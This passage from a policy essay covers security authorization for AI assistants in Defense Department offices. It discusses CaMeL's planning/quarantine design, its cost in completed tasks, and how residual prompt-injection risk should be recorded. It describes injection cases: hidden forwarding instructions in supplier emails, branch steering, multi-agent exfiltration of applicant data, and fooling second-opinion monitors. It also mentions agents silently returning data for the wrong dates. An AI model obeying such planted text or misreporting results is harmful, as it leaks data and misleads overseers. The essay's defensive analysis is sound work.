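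CaMeL, from Google DeepMind (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), is one of the most closely studied designs. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a clerk asks System A to compare the prices in this week's bids and send the result to her colleague Dana.

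1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the bids, gets the price from each one, sorts the prices and sends the list to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a price, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to answer in a fixed form, in this case a number.
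4. The interpreter labels the number with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short piece of code) checks the call and its labels, then allows or refuses it.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the contract folder, only the quarantined model reads the email, and that model cannot forward anything. The program has no step for forwarding the folder, and the email cannot add one.

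*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The tools that run, and their order, must follow a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create new ones. The guarantee does not depend on the model recognizing an attack.

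For the price comparison, protection depends on how the planning model writes the program. If the quarantined model reads each email separately and ordinary code sorts the bids, the supplier's text can change only the supplier's own price, which the supplier could do anyway by writing a false one. If the quarantined model instead gets all the emails at once and is asked to compare them, the supplier's text could remove a rival's bid, even though CaMeL's guarantee would still hold. The owner could prevent this by requiring one fixed program for price comparisons, which an assessor would have to review only once.

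The assessor also has to check that the software matches the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw, found by other researchers, in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks where values came from. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to no, then changes it to yes if an email says the matter is urgent. If the email doesn't say that, the value stays at no and may keep its trusted label, even though it depends on the email's content. A policy that relies on the label could then produce the wrong decision.

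### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which one agent divided among four others. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the drop came from having to fix the plan in advance.

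Most failures happened when a tool's result showed that another step was needed. An ordinary assistant can add a step at that point, but CaMeL can follow only the steps already in its plan. In some cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. In the supply office, the same problem could put last month's bids in this week's comparison, even without an attack.

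In other tests, CaMeL reduced task completion much more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Chang and colleagues found a similarly low completion rate. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a figure of 67%, but the reference they cite for it is a different paper.

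Differences in setup may explain part of this range. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what each tool returns. An owner who skips that work will probably get worse results. Policies can also make the system less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with its policies off, CaMeL let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category on one model. Switching the policies on blocked every attack but caused what the paper calls a "utility collapse".

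An official comparing only attack rates might decide that CaMeL isn't worth its drawbacks. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attack cases succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. They warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work. CaMeL's guarantee would also hold against a stronger attacker, but a static test cannot show that advantage when no attack succeeds against the undefended model.

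### What CaMeL leaves open

The most important gap is that an attacker can influence a choice the plan already contains. If the plan is to alert the warehouse when a delivery is urgent and otherwise file the email, a supplier can trigger the alert by writing that the delivery is urgent. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov (2026) tested this attack, called branch steering, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. It succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents with the plain two-model design, so the design gave almost no protection.

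System A is probably less exposed because it calls named tools instead of interpreting a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, counted about 40 branches in an average plan for screen-operating agents, compared with fewer than four in plans for simulated office, banking and travel tasks. A policy is also easier to write for a tool that sends email than for a mouse click, whose effect depends on where it lands.

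A clerk can also remove the protection by accident. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool. With the policies off, attacks on this task succeeded. A clerk who asks System A to follow the steps in a supplier's message makes much the same request.

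CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker may persuade the user to enter a harmful prompt, and a clerk could do the same by copying part of an email into the chat box. Separating trusted from untrusted text also does not address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. A summary can give a person a false instruction, such as a request to forward a file to an outside address. Tallam and Miller also worry about information leaking through timing or the number of times a program repeats a step, and about organizations having to maintain separate policies for hundreds of tools. They work for a security company and propose remedies, but present little new testing.

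Connecting assistants can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' information to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan. Their revised design, which sends instructions and data between agents separately, stopped all the attacks in their tests but reduced completed tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

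The same could happen if the supply office connected System A to another base's authorized assistant. Each system's package could be accurate while the combination was unsafe. The Department of Defense requires a security agreement when an AI system interacts with systems outside its authorization boundary. The two owners could use that agreement to specify which text each assistant may treat as an instruction.

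CaMeL also checks its policies against one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express a rule such as requiring the assistant to acknowledge every bid it opens before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at Norway's defense research establishment, check the whole plan before it runs. Their software turns the program into a map of its possible paths, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries again. If it finds none, an assessor could file the result as a proof that the plan follows the rules, although the method can reject safe plans and its value depends on how good the rules are.

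Some caution about this evidence is reasonable because Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote three of these papers and works for AI Sequrity. But those papers also report CaMeL's weaknesses in detail, which makes them more credible.

### Why this helps System B less

Restricting what the model can do helps System B much less, because the harm comes from the wrong label. The owner can still limit what people do with the label by setting a rule against cancelling a patrol because of an empty-road report alone. An assessor can read that rule and interview the staff about it, but the rule reduces the work the classifier saves.

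A second sensor can help if the paint does not affect it. Suppose a pattern fools the classifier on 80% of passes, and a thermal camera misses 10% of trucks. If the system raises a flag when either sensor detects a vehicle, it misses at most 10% of the painted trucks, and 8% if the two sensors fail independently. That upper limit is the thermal camera's own miss rate, so the owner needs to know how high that rate is when drivers try to fool the camera too, perhaps with an insulating blanket over the hood.

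More sensors also mean more false alarms. To reduce them, an owner might require both sensors to agree before the system raises a flag. The system would then miss the painted truck whenever either sensor missed it, which is at least 80% of the time. An assessor who confirms only that a second sensor is present would not learn which rule the software uses.

A second classifier watching the same video adds less, because a pattern that fools one classifier often fools another. Foerster and colleagues tested two similar checks on screen-operating agents. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other asked a different model for a second opinion. They targeted each check's weakness, using a fake pop-up against the first and altered pixels in an advertisement against the second. These attacks were on computer screens, so they are only indirect evidence about drones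 and sensors.

Human confirmation mostly protects against false alarms, because the analyst can see a truck the software missed only if the software also sends random frames. People also tire of repeated approval requests and, according to Tallam and Miller, start approving them without reading. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief raises the question of what a human reviewer is expected to verify. System B's analyst can verify whether a frame contains a vehicle. For System A, a clerk could check that the comparison has as many bids as the folder, which takes less than a minute and would catch a missing bid however the supplier had worded the email.

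### Evidence lists for the two systems

The owner of System A could offer the assessor this evidence.

| Evidence for System A | What it fails to show |
|---|---|
| The vendor's published injection results | How the model behaves with this office's mailbox and tools |
| Software inventory and vulnerability scans | Whether the model follows a stranger's instructions |
| Account permissions, with a refused attempt to send mail outside | Whether the assistant gives the clerk a true answer |
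| A test that inserts malicious tool calls directly | Harm through actions that the rules allow |
| A review of CaMeL's interpreter, policies and fixed comparison program | Flaws that the reviewer missed, or what happens when a clerk pastes in an email |
| An independent adaptive test aimed at the price comparison | What a better attacker or a replacement model would change |
| The share of ordinary office tasks completed with CaMeL on | Whether staff will switch to an unapproved tool when the assistant fails |
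| A year of outgoing mail logs | Doctored comparisons that nobody noticed |

System B's list relies more on tests, because there is less that the owner can prove or restrict.

| Evidence for System B | What it fails to show |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary video | How often it misses a driver who is trying to hide |
| A penetration test of the ground station | Any attack that arrives through the camera |
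| A certified result for one patch of a stated size | Larger patches, a second patch, or flights below the stated altitude |
| Drone passes over a truck with ten paint patterns | Patterns that the testers did not try |
| The thermal camera's miss rate against a driver who knows about it | Whether the software raises a flag when only one sensor detects a truck |
| Results from random frames that analysts checked | Trucks that crossed too quickly, or that the analyst also missed |
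| A written rule against relying on an empty-road report alone | Whether a tired watch officer follows it at three in the morning |

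## Recording the risk that remains and deciding whether to authorize

The right-hand columns of those two lists contain the risks that the evidence does not rule out. An official who authorizes System A accepts those risks, so the owner has to record them where the official will read them. Owners usually record risks in the plan of action and milestones, but each entry there needs a correction date, and nobody can say when System A will stop following strangers' instructions.

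### A plan for weaknesses that have a fix

Under Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01, the plan of action sets out how the owner will correct the "unacceptable risks" that an assessor found. The Department therefore assumes that someone has already separated the risks the owner must correct from those the official can accept.

NIST makes the same distinction in its control catalog. Control CA-5 requires the plan of action, which records the work that will correct weaknesses. RA-7, risk response, requires an organization to respond to findings in line with its risk tolerance, and allows it to accept a risk for stated reasons. The organization chooses its response first, then adds an entry to the plan only if it decides to reduce the risk and can't do so at once. According to Special Publication 800-37, NIST's guide to the framework's steps, an accepted weakness stays in the assessment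 report, and staff monitor the risk for changes.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guide for AI systems mixes these two kinds of record. If an owner's tailoring leaves a risk unmitigated, the department requires the owner to have it "tracked and closed" through the plan of action. But if technical staff cannot repair a serious flaw before deployment, the official may use the same plan to justify deployment and note "residual risks that cannot be remediated", even though entries for such risks can never be closed.

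The drafters may have missed the conflict because they were thinking of ordinary flaws. The passage on justifying deployment covers high and critical findings from scans of servers and applications, such as a server flaw whose patch would stop the model from running. Those scans will not report prompt injection, so the owner of System A has to apply the passage by analogy.

The department requires an official who accepts an AI system without monitoring to justify the choice in both the plan of action and an exception to policy, a separate formal document. This is a better way to handle a lasting risk, but the guide does not require an exception when a system will always be open to some attacks.

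An owner who must give a closing date for prompt injection will probably invent one. If the owner extends it by 90 days whenever it comes due, the entry will have had eight extensions after two years, and the people involved will have learned to ignore the date. Even when a fix exists, recording a weakness does not guarantee that it will be corrected. GAO found that one program had fixed only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities.

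### Two entries for prompt injection

Suppose the owner of System A decided against CaMeL because the assistant completed too few office tasks with it. The owner relies instead on the email filter, the limits on the assistant's account and some checks by staff. The table uses invented figures to show a poor entry and a better one for the same weakness.

| Field | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
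| Weakness | The assistant may be susceptible to prompt injection | The assistant sometimes follows instructions in outside emails and documents, and no complete fix is known |
| Measured attack success rate | None | A rival's bid left out in 4 of 500 attempts, a rival's price misstated in 9 of 500 |
| Tests | Vendor's data sheet | Independent adaptive test, January 2027, by two testers over ten working days, with a copy of the filter and a leading AI model. With the filter off, the same attacks succeeded 140 and 165 times in 500 |
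| Harm that remains | "Low" | The office may buy from the wrong supplier on purchases of up to $10,000 |
| Limits on the harm | Install an AI filter | The account cannot send mail or invitations outside. A clerk counts the bids in every comparison. For purchases above $10,000, a person rereads all the bids |
| Person responsible | Information technology section | The head of the supply office, by name |
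| Date | Closes March 31, 2027 | Acceptance expires June 30, 2027, unless the official signs again |
| Events that force a review | None | A new model, tool or data source, a successful attack, a much better attacking model, or use by another organization |

The poor entry could be accurate in every detail. The owner could buy the filter, install it on March 30, and close the entry a day early. The file would then show no open weakness, although the supplier could still test reworded emails on its own copy of the filter until one got through. David C wants risk owners to know that prompt injection remains a residual risk that no product can fully mitigate, but the closed entry would imply that the filter had eliminated it.

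The filter is still worth buying, and its installation belongs in the plan as an ordinary item with a date, to be closed when the work is done. Because the filter removes only part of the weakness, a good plan would also have a separate row for the remaining risk, with a date when acceptance of that risk expires.

The better entry gives the official figures for judging the risk. Misstated prices are the more serious problem because counting the bids will not reveal them. In the test, attacks of this kind succeeded 1.8% of the time, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 3.1%. If the office receives ten such attacks a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17% at the measured rate and 27% at the upper limit. The rule on rereading bids keeps the loss on any one purchase below $10,000, whatever the model does. An official might reasonably accept that risk or ask for a lower threshold.

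The result with the filter off shows that the low rates are due to the filter and not to weak testers.

The better entry can go in the plan of action, but where it is kept affects who reads it. The official should also copy it into the authorization decision document, so that the signature and the accepted risk appear together. An assistant's weakness to jailbreaks needs its own entry, because the attacker is a member of staff and the limits on harm are different.

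### Who may accept it

The risk rating can determine who signs. Under guidance from the Department of the Air Force (2024), subordinate authorizing officials may sign for residual risk rated from very low to moderate. Senior authorizing officials must approve every plan of action that covers a high or very high risk and oversee any case in which a risk rises from low or moderate to high.

This is a sensible way to send hard decisions upward, but it depends heavily on the rating, and no accepted method converts a 1.8% attack success rate into "moderate" or "high". An owner in a hurry has a reason to choose "moderate", because the decision then stays with an official who is closer and probably less busy. A rule that sent every accepted weakness without a known fix to a senior official would remove that incentive, but it would also give senior officials more work.

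For acquisition and testing, the Department of Defense wants a system's risk rating to reflect the most severe threat to any single component (Instruction 8510.01). The owner of System A therefore cannot report a rating that averages the risk to a weak model with the risk to well-defended servers.

### The choices

The official can refuse to authorize the system. David C supports refusal for uses that cannot tolerate the risk left after every safeguard is in place, and he suggests that such uses may not suit a language model at all. His way of judging the worst case is to imagine that the attacker controls the assistant's tools directly. For System A, the attacker would be a supplier who could open the shared folder, read the calendar and write to anyone inside the office. The office could probably survive that if the folder holds old price lists. If it holds the names of confidential sources,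 the official should refuse, however good the test results are, unless the owner removes the assistant's access to the folder.

Even when refusing authorization is the right decision, staff will look for another tool, and in this case one is already available. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and added two more companies' models on August 31, 2026. The platform's version of ChatGPT works with files, so a clerk whose own assistant was refused could upload the week's bids there, along with any hidden instructions in them, and ask for a comparison. Refusing System A would protect the shared folder and the calendar but might not prevent a doctored comparison.

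The official can instead limit how the system is used. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. Under this rule, System A could not open the shared folder or write to staff while reading a supplier's email, because the supplier can't. It also could not hold two suppliers' bids at once, because a supplier may not see a rival's bid. The office would then lose the comparison unless ordinary software put it together from bids that the model had read separately.

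A limit can also be temporary. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the command lets its AI agents do more by themselves as they prove reliable, and that people still check all of their work. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who commands it, said his staff decide daily and weekly which tasks an agent may do alone. The owner of System A could do the same, starting with summaries of internal documents and adding outside mail after the adaptive test. However, reliability in ordinary work is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

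The Department of Defense prescribes authorization with conditions for AI systems whose owners skipped steps or lack enough evidence. It is a poor fit for a known weakness that has no complete fix. Suppose System A's package is complete except for the adaptive test. The official could authorize it on condition that the test takes place within 60 days and that the assistant reads no outside mail until then. The owner can meet both conditions and then receive an ordinary authorization. If the official instead required the owner to eliminate prompt injection, the owner would never meet the condition, and the official would have to keep renewing the conditional authorization or shut down a system that already works as well as it ever will.

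Instruction 8510.01 also mentions an interim authorization to test. That would suit System B, whose owner cannot measure how often the classifier misses painted trucks until the drone is allowed to fly over some.

The remaining choice is to accept the risk openly, in an entry like the better one above. This is the most honest course when the weakness is permanent, the possible harm is bounded and the system is useful. The entry records who accepted a specific harm, without an invented closing date. It is a poor choice when the entry contains only the word "low", because the official is then accepting a risk that nobody has described.

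The same reasoning applies to System B, although David C wrote about language models. Suppose the best paint pattern hides the truck from the classifier on 12 of 50 passes. An official could accept that risk if the base uses the classifier's flags to send extra patrols, since a missed truck then leaves the base no worse off than it was without the drone. If the base wants to cancel patrols when the classifier reports an empty road, the painted truck gets through because of the system, and the official should limit the system's use or refuse to authorize it.

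### The case for an informed signature

People who think documenting and accepting risk is enough have a good argument about responsibility. Every military activity carries risk, and someone who knows the mission has to weigh it. Under instruction 8510.01, authorizing officials must work for the government, complete training and have expertise in the technology they authorize. The Department of Defense also requires their annual evaluations to cover how well they manage and reduce cybersecurity risk. A tester who reports a 1.8% attack success rate does not know how a late shipment of spare parts would affect the base, but an official can find out.

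They also argue that delay is itself a risk. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy does not define "alignment", which could refer to how well models follow people's intentions or to agreement among offices. Either way, it directs officials to lean toward approval. The Secretary of War also told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

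In October, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, made a similar point about AI agents that defend networks. According to MeriTalk, he argued that enemies will use the technology whatever rules the Army sets, so the Army's defenders need it too. The argument is strong for network defense, where an attacker with AI may act faster than a person can respond. It is weaker for System A, because an enemy gains little if the supply office compares bids by hand for another month.

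An office can also calculate the time it would lose by waiting for a test. Suppose System A would save 20 clerks half an hour a day each, or ten hours a day in total. The adaptive test in the better entry takes two testers ten working days. If the office waits for the result, it loses 100 hours of clerks' time and spends 160 hours of testers' time. That is a modest amount of time for a system that may run for years, and the office can reduce the loss by using the assistant on internal documents in the meantime. For a tool that helps troops under fire, a ten-day delay could do far more harm, and an official might rightly sign first and test later. Whether to authorize before testing therefore depends on the system, and delay does not justify skipping the test in general.

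If the department adopted a requirement to test and disclose, the board could probably waive it for a program in a hurry. An owner who gets such a waiver should record it in the entry's row for test results.

### How acceptance becomes routine

The opposite case rests on the feedback officials get after they decide. An official who refuses a system hears from the program office the same day, but one who accepts a risk usually hears nothing, because staff rarely notice a doctored comparison. After ten acceptances with no reported problems, the eleventh feels safe, although the official has learned almost nothing about whether the first ten were right. System owners will also copy the wording of entries that passed, until every package contains the same paragraph.

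The department's current measures also favor approving systems over delaying them. The January 2026 strategy calls for monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects deploy, and for measures of how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect the mission, but not for any measure of how often attacks on them succeed. The figures will therefore show when an official delays a system but not when one accepts a poorly understood risk.

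When each official accepts risk separately, the total is also hard to see. At the measured rate in the better entry, one office has a 17% chance of a doctored price in a year. If 40 supply offices accepted the same entry, each official would have accepted a modest risk, but the department would be practically certain to have incidents, probably in about seven offices each year. Instruction 8510.01 requires reporting authorization decisions, significant vulnerabilities and risks to the organization's leaders. The department could therefore add up the entries if owners wrote them in a comparable form, but it could not add up ratings of "low".

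The official may also be unable to judge whether 1.8% is good, since few authorizing officials have run an adaptive test. In June 2026 Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programs at the Defense Information Systems Agency, said the department still has to work out how to be confident in AI tools that make their own decisions in defending networks. He wanted to know that officials could accredit such decisions and that adversaries had not hijacked them, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. Hermann was not talking about office assistants, but if a senior manager of cyber programs regards that question as open, an authorizing official at a supply depot is unlikely to have settled it.

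The expertise requirement answers this objection only partly. An official may be an expert on cloud servers, which make up most of System A, and know nothing about language models. The owner can help by presenting the measured rate alongside others that the official understands, such as the rate with the filter off and the clerks' own error rate. If clerks working by hand misstate a price in 1 comparison out of 200, the official can compare that 0.5% with the measured 1.8%. The comparison has limits, because clerks' errors hurt suppliers at random, while the attack always favors the attacker and happens only when somebody tries it.

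The objection about routine is the harder of the two to answer, because better explanations do not change what happens to an official who says no. An expiry date helps more, because the authorization lapses unless somebody brings new evidence every six months. It will only work if officials let some entries expire. A June renewal that repeats the January test results is no different from the 90-day extension.

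### A change of model

The risk acceptance in the better entry covers only one model, in one office, against attackers the testers could imitate. Of these three, the model will probably change first, because the Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and has made this a primary criterion for buying them.

If the vendor of System A issues six new models a year, repeating the full test each time would take 120 days of testers' work. An owner could instead have an automated attacker write new attacks against every new model, make 500 attempts for each goal, and call the testers back only if more attempts succeed than last time. This check fits easily within 30 days, but the owner should still repeat the full test before the expiry date.

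An office may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Early in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the department declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal, according to Vincent. In the meantime, an office whose assistant ran on an Anthropic model would have had to switch to another model, and the attack rate measured on the old one would no longer have applied.

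A vendor that runs the model in its own cloud can replace it without touching anything on the base, so the authorizing official may not know there is a new model to review. The owner should therefore have a contract that requires notice of every change and lets the office stay on the old version until the official has reviewed the new one. The Department of War already requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test software. A similar record for System A would show which model each test result came from.

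### New attacks, tools and data

A new attack can invalidate an old test result even if System A hasn't changed. The owner needs a named person to watch for published attacks on the same model or filter, and for new AI models that are much better at writing attacks. Since September 2026, the Department of War has required its components to make vendors report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities in software on its networks. A vendor probably wouldn't count a new way of wording an injection as a vulnerability, so the contract should say that it is one.

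The assistant's own logs can also give warning. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal its early stages. Suppose the mail server refuses 14 attempts by System A to email an outside address in one week, after months with none. The refusals prevented a leak, but they also show that somebody is getting instructions through the filter. That should reopen the authorization decision, because an attacker who can trigger an outside message can probably also trigger an action that the rules allow.

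Under the Department of Defense's newer framework, the *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a watch officer on the team that defends the network can decide to disconnect a system when a high risk appears. This is much faster than a new authorization decision. An owner could include the refused messages among the alerts that reach the watch officer. A doctored price comparison would cause no alert, so this safeguard covers attacks on the assistant's tools better than attacks on its answers.

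New tools and new data are easier to overlook because they often look like small improvements. For example, an administrator might change one setting so that the assistant can invite suppliers to meetings. The assistant can now send text outside, which removes a limit that the official relied on. A new data source can likewise remove a limit on what the assistant reads, for example when the office connects a shared drive where contractors can upload files that the email filter never checks.

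Instruction 8510.01 requires owners to update their risk management work for any significant modification, and an administrator could honestly think that changing one setting is not significant. The better entry avoids that judgment by listing any new tool or data source as a reason for review. The review can be short. The owner repeats David C's question about what a stranger could do with the assistant's tools and compares the answer with the harm the official accepted. For System B, the equivalent changes would be a new camera, a higher flight altitude, or letting the flags open and close a gate without an analyst.

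### Reuse by another organization

Another base may want to rely on the first authorization to use System A. The Department of War asked for rapid reciprocity of this kind in its strategy. Its September 2026 software instruction requires certain software platforms to produce standard evidence, such as component inventories, security scans and records of how the software was built. Authorizing officials "will accept" this evidence instead of repeating the assessment. The evidence must also identify residual risks, including known weaknesses.

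The last requirement is the most useful for System A. The second base would receive the measured rates, the limits and the name of someone to call with the better entry, but only a closed item and no warning with the poor one. The instruction may not apply to System A unless one of those platforms delivers it, but an owner can follow the same practice voluntarily.

An official can accept another organization's evidence without accepting the risk that organization accepted. The Department of Defense's AI guide calls for the receiving organization to check that the evidence meets the requirements of the new use. Suppose a medical unit wants System A to summarize referral letters from civilian doctors. It can reuse the software inventory, the scans and the review of the account's permissions, because these describe the same software. It cannot reuse the attack success rates, because they measured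 how often a supplier could change a price comparison, and an outsider who wants to change a summary of a referral letter has a different goal. The $10,000 ceiling also would not limit the harm if a summary left out an allergy.

The medical unit would need its own adaptive test and its own entry, with a different harm and responsible person. It might conclude that even the lowest rate of wrong summaries the test could confirm is too high. Its official would then have to refuse the system, even though the supply office was right to accept it.
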